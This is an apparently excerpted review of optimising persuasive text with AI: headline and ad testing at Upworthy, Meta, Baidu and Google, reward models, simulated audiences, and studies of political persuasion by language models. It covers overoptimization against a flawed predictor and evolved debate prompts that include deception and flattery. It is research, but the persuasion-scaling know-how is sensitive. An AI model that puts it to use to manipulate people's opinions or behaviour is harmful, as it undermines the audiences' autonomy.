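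Worden replies that MacKay's model has no relevance to living things, because the effects of genes on fitness don't simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so one bad enzyme can cancel the benefit of all the good ones.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound that helps to explain the disagreement. They measure information, D, as the difference in bits between the outcomes that selection produces and those that would occur without it. In one generation it can grow by at most

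ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

where N is now the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when each offspring has two selected parents. ⟨C⟩ is the average cost of selection, which rises as reproduction becomes more unequal. If some members have many offspring and others none, C is high.

A population can gain up to N bits per unit of cost when selection acts weakly on each position in the genome, but only one bit when selection is so strong that a single variant takes over at once. Hledík and colleagues say this is why earlier work that ignored chance reached much stricter limits. A publisher who gives all the views to one of n lines is applying this strong kind of selection, with a cost of log₂(n) and a gain of no more than log₂(n) bits. Strong selection also reduces variety, so it can raise the immediate gain and lower the long-term one.

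An advertiser can do better by testing parts as well as whole advertisements. Suppose an advertisement has ten parts, such as the headline, the picture and the offer, and each part has two versions. There are 1,024 combinations, so with a million views, each combination gets fewer than 1,000. But each version of a part appears in half of the views, or about 500,000. If the parts matter equally, their effects add up, and the combinations have the same spread of 0.15 points as before, the advertiser will almost always identify the better version of each part. Combining the ten better versions then gains about 0.47 points, compared with 0.13 from picking one advertisement out of a thousand by its own score.

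This is MacKay's result applied to advertising, and Worden's objection applies too. If the publisher averages over all the combinations, it could discard a headline riddle that works only when paired with its answer.

### What the writer already knows

The limits on selection apply only to what the current audience adds, not to information a writer or model already has before the test. If a model's first draft is a grammatical line about bicycle repairs, it already contains most of the 190 bits that random typing would have to gain from selection. Those bits come from the model's training, and so from choices people made earlier.

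The same arithmetic can express the value of guidance as an equivalent amount of testing. In the earlier example of coupled edits, guidance raised the chance of each useful edit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. This hundredfold increase is worth 6.6 bits, as much as choosing the best of 100 random variants without error. For three edits that have to occur together, guidance is worth about 20 bits, equivalent to choosing the best of a million.

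A model may have only a fraction of a bit of information about which of two good lines will get more clicks, but even that would be useful. If its guesses had a correlation of 0.5 with the true click-through rates in the million-view example, each guess would supply as much information as about 4,600 views of that line. Guesses for 100 lines would supply as much as almost half a million views.

If a model is wrongly biased against the best wording, making it ten times less likely than it would otherwise be, selection has to supply an extra 3.3 bits of information to make up for it.

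### Thirty-two thousand headline tests

Human writers at the American website Upworthy prepared several "packages" for an article, each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short description, and the site tested them by showing each visitor one at random. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) collects all 32,487 tests that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests covered 150,817 packages and recorded 8.2 million clicks from 538 million views.

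Upworthy had a large audience but split it across so many tests that each package got only about 3,570 views on average. With an average click-through rate of 1.5%, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 percentage points or more, which means one headline getting about 50% more clicks than its rival. Smaller differences could still influence which package won, but luck often decided between close competitors.

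The editors watched the results come in and stopped a test when they thought they had seen enough, without calculating in advance how many views it needed. Stopping this way makes a lead that is due to chance more likely to count as a win. Sometimes they published a package other than the top scorer. If they disliked all the results, they could change the packages and test again, so some articles went through more than one round.

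By the end of 2013, people shared Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all the mainstream American media combined. Not all of this can be credited to testing, because the site also chose stories for their emotional appeal, and no comparable site did the same without testing. The advantage didn't last. Competitors copied its headline style, and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking system to show fewer stories with such headlines.

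The archive contains more information than the editors could use at the time, because patterns in what makes a headline work are easier to find across thousands of tests than in one. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of the tests, with about 105,000 variations, and found that negative words attracted clicks. Upworthy's writers had used positive words slightly more often than negative ones. A model that learned from the whole archive could use this pattern when writing the next headline.

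Matias, Munger and colleagues' *Correction to* the Upworthy Research Archive reports likely problems with the random assignment in 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, between June 2013 and January 2014. For part of that time, the system that handled heavy traffic seems to have served only one package at a time. According to the archive's *About the Archive*, a review with the researchers behind six published studies found no material change to earlier findings, but the team advises against using tests from that period to confirm a hypothesis.

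### How much political advertisements differ

Political campaigns have also tested human-made messages on a large scale, judging them by people's stated opinions. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning groups paid the technology company Swayable to test their video advertisements before broadcasting them. Swayable randomly assigned respondents to watch one of the videos or an unrelated public service announcement, and then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive of these tests covers 146 experiments and 617 advertisements, including those that failed, because the campaigns couldn't choose which results to share.

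The table gives the average effect on vote choice and the standard deviation of the true effects, after removing the variation due to chance, both in percentage points. The last column, calculated with the sample-size formula, gives the number of people who would have to watch each of two advertisements to detect a difference of one standard deviation between their effects.

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation | Respondents per advertisement |
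|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.5 | 18,000 |
| 2020, Congress and state offices | 1.2 | 0.5 | 160,000 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 444,000 |

These sample sizes assume a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, which requires the most respondents. Asking people about their party and earlier opinions greatly reduces the number needed. If those answers explain 80% of the variation in voting intention, a fifth as many respondents are enough.

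The differences are small in absolute terms but large compared with the average effect. Across the three groups, the standard deviation of the effects was about half the average, so choosing the best of ten advertisements would produce about 80% more persuasion than using a typical one. Simulations based on the archive suggest that a campaign with a media budget between $500,000 and $5 million should spend 10 to 13% of it on testing. This result depends on the assumption that differences between advertisements shrink in the same proportion as average effects when voters see them at home instead of in a survey, which nobody has properly tested.

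Theories of persuasion did little to predict which advertisements would work best. Research assistants coded each advertisement for features such as negative tone, emotional appeal, factual detail and who delivered the message. Of 39 comparisons of a feature's effect across elections, only one was consistent and statistically significant. "Pushier" advertisements improved people's opinion of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races but had no consistent effect on vote choice. Features that seemed to help in 2018 often didn't in 2020.

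These results suggest that a writer's prior knowledge is of limited use. Campaign professionals made all these advertisements, and neither their rules of thumb nor the academic literature reliably predicted which would be good and which very good. A model that has read the same literature would have the same weakness. It might still recognise patterns that the coders didn't look for, or learn during a campaign from results that apply only to that election.

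### Fast and slow reactions

A publisher can count clicks within hours, so a website with enough visitors can complete several rounds in a day. Sales may take days or weeks to arrive. A survey right after a message is also fairly quick, but it measures an opinion that may not last. Across 49 field experiments on American campaigns, the best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on how people voted in general elections was zero. Contact early in a campaign often seemed to persuade people when researchers measured its effect immediately, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day.

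Measuring lasting change means surveying people again later, which takes more respondents as well as more time. Suppose one message leads another by 2 points straight after reading and by 1 point a month later. The immediate test needs 10,000 respondents per message, but the later one needs 40,000 because detecting half the difference takes four times as many people. If only 40% of people answer the second survey, the publisher has to recruit 100,000 per message. A three-month campaign that waits a month for each result can complete at most three rounds.

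When researchers retested some policy advertisements after six months, the ones that had done better in the first test tended to do better again, so a campaign can sometimes reuse a ranking instead of repeating the whole search. But the ranking covers only immediate effects, so the campaign still wouldn't know which effects last.

Whether a fast signal is good enough depends on its correlation with the slow one. Suppose a charity can either use clicks to pick the best of 40 messages with a reliability of 0.64, or use a survey of lasting opinions to pick the best of 5 with a reliability of 0.25. The survey produces an expected gain in persuasion of 0.58 standard deviations. Clicks produce an expected gain of 1.73 standard deviations multiplied by their correlation with lasting persuasion, so they do better in a single round if that correlation is above about a third. With a weaker positive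 correlation, the charity might still gain more from clicks by running many rounds in the time one survey takes. Extra rounds don't help if the correlation is zero, and they make the messages less persuasive if it is negative.

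## Predicted and simulated reactions in place of real ones

A publisher can avoid most human testing by predicting how readers will react. For example, a language model writes a thousand lines, a program scores them all within minutes, and only the top forty go to readers. Scoring takes computing power but no reader views, so a search can run many rounds between live tests.

The scores can come from a reward model, a model trained on past reactions to predict how well a new text will do. A publisher without past reactions to train on can instead simulate an audience by prompting language models to react as members of the public would.

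### Learning from pairs with a known winner

Click-through rates from different campaigns are hard to compare. A line offering a free brake check will probably beat one for a full-price service, however well either is written. Many reward models therefore learn from pairs of texts that competed on equal terms. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each text a score, s, and converts the difference between two scores into the chance that A beats B:

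P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When a reward model gives two texts equal scores, it gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. During training, the model scores both texts in a pair and receives a penalty of −ln P, where P is the chance it gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.13 if that chance was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The trained model can then score lines that nobody has seen. Developers can also use its scores to train the language model that writes the texts, as Meta did with a model that writes advertisements.

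Training only on wins and losses discards the margin of each win. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained a model on view and click counts from the Upworthy headline tests, with a separate term for the appeal of each article. When they replaced the counts with wins and losses, accuracy fell.

### Trained and prompted predictors

Jung and An trained their models on headline tests from before October 2014 and evaluated them on later ones. They compared these models with others that they only prompted to pick the headline that would get more clicks.

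| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters, prompted | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model, prompted | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on past winners | about 75% |
| Model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 87.4% |

Past clicks mattered far more than the size of the model. But the pairs were easy, because Jung and An used only the most clearly different pair from each test, and a third of the tests had no clearly different pair. The best model picked the winner from all the headlines in a test, about four on average, 47% of the time. All the data came from one publisher between 2013 and 2015.

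The advantage of training depended on what the researchers were predicting. A trained model that received the title and text from the video frames correctly judged 78% of pairs when predicting likes on 200 new short videos, compared with 58% for a prompted model. No text-only method predicted how long people watched a video much better than chance.

Prompted models also make consistent mistakes. At Upworthy, headlines with a question mark lost more often than they won, but the prompted 8-billion-parameter model favoured them. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren asked a different model, GPT-4o mini, to predict click-through rates. It correctly predicted that questions would do worse, but by 0.045 percentage points instead of the actual 0.116.

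### Simulated audiences

Having a model play several different readers doesn't necessarily improve its predictions of how real readers will react. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, compared a panel of ten invented readers with a prompt that described only a generic reader. Each method scored every headline 30 times in 188 Upworthy tests with clear winners. With GPT-4.1, the panel picked the winner 42% of the time and the generic reader 62%. A Gemini model showed a similar gap. The study tested only one panel, and the panel did better in a less controlled comparison on Reddit posts.

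Detailed information about real customers may not be enough to predict their reactions either. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 marketing tests at Amazon, using 1,000 simulated customers per test, each based on a real participant. In 70% of tests, the simulation correctly predicted whether the new version would do better or worse. Always predicting "better" would have been right in 57% of tests, and a repeat of the same live test would have agreed with the original only about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero therefore don't regard the 70% as clear evidence that the simulation could tell good versions from bad.

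The simulated customers also overreacted to changes. To correct this, Hut and Masoero ran the simulation on a period before each test, for which they already knew how the real customers had behaved, and adjusted its output to match. In 16 tests this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. However, ranking the candidates correctly matters more in a search than predicting the size of their effects, and shrinking every predicted effect mostly leaves the ranking unchanged.

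Language models have predicted changes in opinion well in some studies and poorly in others. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used online discussions in which people had stated whether a reply changed their view. The models' judgements agreed only slightly with people's own reports, at 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

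The two findings are compatible. The first concerns average effects, which can differ widely across experiments on many topics, while the second concerns whether one argument moved one person. A campaign choosing among drafts needs only the average reaction to each, but the drafts all make a similar case, and their effects may differ by a fraction of a point. A correlation of 0.85 across topics doesn't show that a model can rank such drafts.

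### When a prediction beats a small test

A predictor can be compared with a live test by asking how much of the best possible gain each one captures. If predicted and true click-through rates have a correlation of r, choosing the line with the highest prediction gains cσr on average. Choosing by a live test gains cσ√R, where R is the test's reliability. The prediction is therefore better when r² is greater than R. In terms of views per line, m, this means

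m < r²/(1 − r²) × p(1−p)/σ²

In the earlier million-view example, the last fraction is about 14,000 views.

| Correlation with true rates | Random pairs ranked correctly | Live test it can match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 140 views per line |
| 0.3 | 60% | 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 4,600 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 13,000 |

The middle column assumes normal distributions and randomly picked pairs, so it doesn't apply to Jung and An's 87%, which came from pairs that were unusually easy to tell apart. The number of views also depends on how much the lines differ. If their true rates were half as spread out, each prediction would be worth four times as many views at the same correlation. But the correlation would probably fall, because similar lines are also harder for a model to rank.

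Predictions are most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a model writes 1,000 lines, a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 selects the top 40, and those 40 share the million views. The winner's expected lead over the average line is about 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.26 from testing 40 unscreened lines and 0.24 from using the predictor's top choice without a test. Even if the predictor's correlation is only 0.2, screening before the test gives a lead of about 0.32, because the live test catches many of the predictor's mistakes.

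### Predictions as imaginary views

The million-view example uses the predictions only before the live test, but they can also help interpret its results. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict headlines' click-through rates. The model picked the best headline in 47% of Upworthy tests, compared with 33% for random guessing and at most 40% for prompted GPT-4.

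LOLA treats each predicted click rate as if it came from 1,000 earlier views, so a prediction of 1.4% counts as 14 clicks. If the headline then gets 10 clicks from 1,000 real views, the estimate becomes 24 out of 2,000, or 1.2%. A bandit algorithm repeatedly shows the headline with the highest plausible click rate. It calculates this upper limit for each headline both with and without the imaginary views and uses the lower figure, so a headline that the model overrates soon loses its advantage.

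Ye and colleagues tested LOLA by replaying Upworthy's results. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA collected than three alternatives. The ordinary test used a fifth of the views to compare headlines, then showed the winner in the rest.

| Total views per headline | Ordinary test | Bandit without predictions | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
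| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

Prediction alone also beat the ordinary test at 400 views per headline, when the test used only 80 of those views to compare headlines. By 1,000 views per headline, the two methods performed equally well.

LOLA reduced the number of views needed by much less when the aim was to identify a good headline rather than to collect clicks. A version built for that purpose used 1.47% fewer views than an ordinary test. It was also right 2.4 percentage points more often, so it would save more views at equal accuracy.

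The replay probably understates how useful predictions are, because it treated each headline's recorded click-through rate as its true rate. Chance alone moves a rate based on Upworthy's typical sample by about 0.19 percentage points. Simulated readers could reveal these chance differences, but no model could have predicted them from the text.

### Evolution with model judges

Some researchers have removed people from the loop altogether. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, evolved instructions for winning debates. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. A third copy, which had not seen the story, chose the winner. The search started with 35 prompts in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, it dropped the worse half of each family and had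 a model write replacements based on the survivors. (One family did the reverse and kept its worst prompts, as a check on the method.)

The prompts received Elo ratings, as chess players do. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where one unit of s is about 174 points. Excluding the reversed family, the evolved prompts averaged 544 points, while the same number of prompts written without selection averaged 412. A 132-point lead corresponds to winning about 68% of debates. The evolved prompts were also more varied, probably because each family evolved separately. The 20 generations required at least 8,000 debates, which would have been slow and expensive with human judges.

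Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to change the opinion of a simulated receiver, played by a Llama model. The receiver gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. Three rounds of argument moved it 0.21 points towards the persuader's position before training and 0.38 points after. Training also improved the persuader's results with two receivers it had not trained on. The shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points for a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 for a Qwen model.

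Neither study measured whether the messages persuaded people. Cheng and You recruited 45 participants, but only to judge whether the simulated receiver's reactions were reasonable. The choice of receiver also mattered more than the training, since the untrained persuader moved the Mistral model six times as far as the Llama model. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, similarly found that the best tactic for making a model accept a false fact varied by model. A search that selects messages by one model's reactions may therefore favor messages that exploit that model's weaknesses.

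### When the predicted score keeps rising

Overoptimization happens when a search keeps raising the predicted score after the real one has stopped improving. Every predictor overrates some features of a text, and selecting the highest scores favours texts with those features. A live test also tends to overrate its winner, an effect called the winner's curse, but that error comes from luck with readers, which doesn't carry over to the next test. A predictor repeats its mistake whenever it scores the same kind of line, so a search can build on that mistake round after round.

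Suppose the bicycle shop's predictor correctly favours lines that name a specific worry but wrongly favours questions. The early rounds select for both. Once every line names a worry, adding questions is the easiest way left to raise the predicted rate. In the invented figures below, the questions added in each round raise the predicted rate by 0.05 points but lower the real rate by 0.03 points.

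| Round | Predicted click-through rate | Real click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.17% |
| 2 | 1.40% | 1.24% |
| 3 | 1.50% | 1.26% |
| 4 | 1.57% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 1.63% | 1.23% |

The shop should have stopped after round 3, but the predicted scores don't show this. The search that produced incomplete transaction schedules exploited a faulty scoring program in the same way.

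Fresh human data corrects the predictor's mistakes that the search has exploited. The shop can show readers a few lines from the latest batch and add the results to the training data. The predictor then learns that questions do badly, and the search has to look for improvements elsewhere. The search may find another mistake, so the shop has to repeat the correction. It should also test some low-scoring lines, since otherwise it will never discover good ones that the predictor underrates. Ye and colleagues recommend frequent retraining because readers' tastes also change.

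Human results can also correct a predictor without retraining it. Persson and colleagues used them to adjust GPT-4o mini's predictions, and the estimated loss from question headlines rose from 0.045 to 0.079 points, closer to the true 0.116. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several ways of combining predictions with human responses and provides software for dividing a budget between the two.

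Checking for overoptimization takes much less data than measuring the decline. The shop would need about 2.2 million views of each line to detect the fall from 1.26% to 1.23%. But by round 5 the prediction is 0.40 percentage points too high, and about 7,000 views of the latest lines would usually be enough to detect this error. The shop's platform provides that many in under two hours.

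## Measured gains with real audiences

Publishers have to show the new texts to people to find out whether predicted gains are real. Companies and research groups have done this many times, but their experiments measure different things. Some compare a model's texts with other texts before any reader has reacted to either, which shows which texts are better at the start. Others use past reactions once, to train the model or to choose among its drafts, and measure the gain from that single round of selection. Measuring adaptation over several rounds takes more work, because the reactions to each batch have to shape the next.

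### Facebook advertisements trained on clicks

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta added to the page where advertisers create Facebook ads. The model suggests variations on the text an advertiser types, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Each ad can have up to five versions of its text, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best.

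Jiang and colleagues took their training data from an older Meta tool that tested several versions of an advertisement, all written by hand by the advertiser. They paired advertisements that had the same image and targeting but different wording, and kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each. This left about 7 million pairs, which they used to train a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click-through rate. A version of the model that predicted each text's rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. Jung and An found the opposite with Upworthy's headlines, perhaps because their model had a separate term for each article's appeal.

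The reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs. Much of the error may have come from noise in the data. At a click-through rate of 3%, chance typically moves a rate based on 2,000 views by 0.38 percentage points, so many recorded winners probably won by luck. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in the million-view example, and every text had the minimum number of views, even a perfect predictor would match the recorded winner in only about 62% of pairs.

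Jiang and colleagues next trained the writer, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using about 5.5 million human-written texts as starting points. The writer produced variations, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring wording more likely. One penalty discouraged long texts and another kept the writer close to its original style. The predicted score rose reliably, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop training, the researchers used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

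The live test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Meta randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest a model without this training. The two groups created about 640,000 ad variants in total. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296).

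The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 13%. Click-through rates vary far more between advertisers than between the two models. Before the test, advertisers' rates averaged 2.7% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and a few very large advertisers had a disproportionate share of the views. The unadjusted rates in the test were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative gap of 13%. Adjusting for each advertiser's past results and other characteristics halved that gap.

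Advertisers in both groups had access to a language model. The comparison group's was the same Llama 2 model, trained to imitate rewrites that a larger model and human contractors had produced from instructions such as "make actionable". The 6.7% therefore measures the gain from training on click data for a model that could already write advertisements. The test doesn't show how either model would compare with advertisers writing alone.

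Advertisers also had to approve each text before it ran. The measured click-through rate covers all their new advertisements meant to prompt an immediate action, including those with text written entirely by people, so the gain for text AdLlama wrote could have been larger. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variants, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but no more advertisements. The extra variants gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, but this probably explains little of the gain. If click-through rates have a spread of 0.15 points across variants, going from three variants to four raises the expected rate of the best one by only about 0.03 points.

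AdLlama went through one round of selection. It was trained on reactions to advertisements that people had written before the test, and the results of its own texts didn't go back into its training. Jiang and colleagues call this a single round of offline learning and suggest repeated rounds as a next step. They also note that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

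### Advertising tests at Baidu, Google and Meta

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese search company Baidu trained a language model to write advertisements. The researchers started with a model of 8 billion parameters and 400,000 search advertisements. They rewarded the model for the predicted share of views that would lead to a click and then a conversion (a purchase or similar action), and also for accuracy, compliance with advertising rules and variety.

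| Model | Texts that passed the compliance check | Conversions per view, compared with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Old production model | 73.0% | |
| Model trained to imitate selected advertisements | 82.7% | +5.25% |
| RELATE | 94.0% | +9.19% |

All three models had learned from advertisements with high click-through rates, so the 9.19% gain is over a model that already used past reactions. The fairest measure of what the reward training added is RELATE's lead of about 3.7% over the imitation model, which again comes from one round of selection. The paper reports that the live improvement was statistically significant but doesn't give the number of users or the length of the test.

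The Baidu experiments also measured how much optimizing for conversions reduced the quality and variety of advertisements. When the researchers added predicted conversions to a reward for correct length and format, the predicted conversion rate rose from 0.13% to 0.45%. But the variety score fell from 0.48 to 0.21, and the score for relevance, correctness and low risk fell from 0.88 to 0.66. The complete system raised both scores above 0.9, but its predicted conversion rate was only 0.20%. Baidu cares about variety partly because people respond less to an advertisement they have seen many times.

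On Google, advertisements from a tailored model got more clicks than those by human writers because Google showed the model's advertisements more often. *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* (Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel, 2026) used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and steered it towards words from the top search results and the advertiser's web page. A program scored the drafts on how well they matched those pages, and experts made minor edits to the best draft for each of 208 search terms. The researchers compared these advertisements with ones that trained students wrote for the same terms and with 28 existing advertisements by professionals.

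| Advertiser and writer | Views | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school: model with human edits | 21,252 | 2,002 | 9.4% |
| Business school: students | 17,374 | 1,802 | 10.4% |
| Business school: professionals | 9,741 | 1,330 | 13.7% |
| IT company: model with human edits | 34,590 | 1,507 | 4.4% |
| IT company: students | 12,031 | 530 | 4.4% |
| IT company: professionals | 1,255 | 7 | 0.6% |

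The model's advertisements got the most clicks for both companies, but they drew no more clicks per view than the students' did. For the business school, the professionals' advertisements had the highest click-through rate, possibly because they mentioned the well-known school's name more often. These rates don't measure persuasion alone, because Google decides which searches each advertisement appears under and how high on the page. Readers' reactions played no part in choosing the drafts, so the experiment measures a starting point for the advertisements' evolution. The model also saved about 19 hours of work on the 208 advertisements, or five and a half minutes each.

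A small test on Meta's platforms found no clear benefit from tailoring text to an audience. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) had models write advertisements for a newspaper article, aimed at women, men, young adults or older adults. They compared three kinds of tailored text with a general text and with the image without text. No kind of tailoring significantly raised engagement overall, and adapting the tone to older adults significantly reduced their engagement. The image alone did about as well as most of the texts in every group except older adults.

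Each version reached only 482 to 816 people, too few to rule out a useful gain. Engagement was typically a little over 20%, so detecting a 6.7% improvement like AdLlama's would take about 12,000 people per version. Meta's system also chose which users saw each advertisement, so the versions may have reached different kinds of people. In a separate test without targeting, text in a tone meant for women reduced men's share of the audience from 63% to 54%, while text in a tone meant for older adults reduced older adults' share from 14% to 8%. This study also measures starting points and had no human-written advertisements for comparison.

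Surveys are cheaper than live tests, but what people say they like may not predict what they do. El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people about advertisements that had already been tested live. Most groups chose the general text most often, although it had done no better than the tailored ones in the live test. In Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues' *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 800 participants preferred a model's advertisements to those of human experts 59% of the time. An earlier group of 400 had shown no clear preference between model and human advertisements tailored to their personalities. Both of these results are for initial advertisements, before any rounds of selection.

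### Size, training and prompting in political persuasion

Changing beliefs is a different task from attracting clicks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

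They also tested 200-word written messages, which are closer to ordinary campaign material. These moved opinion by about 7 points, while conversations with the same models moved it 41% to 52% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with one model, GPT-4o, remained.

The table shows the effect of each main change separately. Persuasion is in points on the 100-point scale, and the last column gives the change in the percentage of factual claims that a checking model rated accurate.

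| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in the model's original training | +1.59 | higher in open models, no steady pattern in commercial ones |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | +0.63 | |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
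| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 | −10 to −16, in the most persuasive models |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | |

Model size, prompting and personalisation all affect how persuasive the content is to begin with. Increasing computing tenfold made less difference than the developer's additional training. For example, the newer of two versions of GPT-4o was much more persuasive, though they were about the same size. The best of eight prompts, which told the model to use facts and evidence, increased the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points (27%). Some prompts that used well-known persuasion techniques, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. None of the personalisation methods added more than one point.

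The reward model provides one round of selection. Trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, it predicts how far a reply will move someone's opinion. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to move opinion most. This increased the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

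Commercial models gained much less from the same procedure. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar for the reward model's choice to make much difference. In the formula for one round, gain = m + cσ, developer training can raise the average m but reduce the spread σ, so a publisher with a very good model may gain little from choosing among its drafts. The reward model also chose only among replies to the same prompt, and the researchers expect larger gains from choosing across prompts.

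*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found nearly the reverse pattern. In it, 835 Americans read short political texts written by an 8-billion-parameter model at different stages of training. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03.

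The imitation stage raised the starting point, and the stage with pairs was an attempt at one round of selection. With about 167 people in each group, the second stage could still have added as much as 0.2 standard deviations without the study detecting it. That stage also changed the model itself, whereas the reward model in the *Levers* experiments only picked from the drafts of an unchanged writing model. The imitation stage was also compared with an unusually weak baseline, a model trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that every use of past reactions will make texts more persuasive.

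### Models against human persuaders

Before mid-2025, models and people were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 direct comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models' lead was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093).

This estimate describes the starting point and averages over very different cases. About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, both now very old, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The data can't separate the variation due to newer models from the variation due to other factors, such as using conversations instead of single messages.

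Newer models are clearly more persuasive than people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models from several companies with people who had strong incentives to do well, including prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in opinion, in points, and how much further the models moved opinions than people did.

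| Human persuaders | Effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

This lead appears to come from how much the models write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. So the models' advantage in conversation may not carry over to a short advertisement, which has no room for extra claims.

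The models also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the model increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The models' effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4.

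A model that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at prompting action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with a model raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that effects on attitudes correlated with effects on behaviour. If that holds for individual messages, a charity that selects its appeals by how much they change opinions could improve them on that measure over many rounds without raising any more money.

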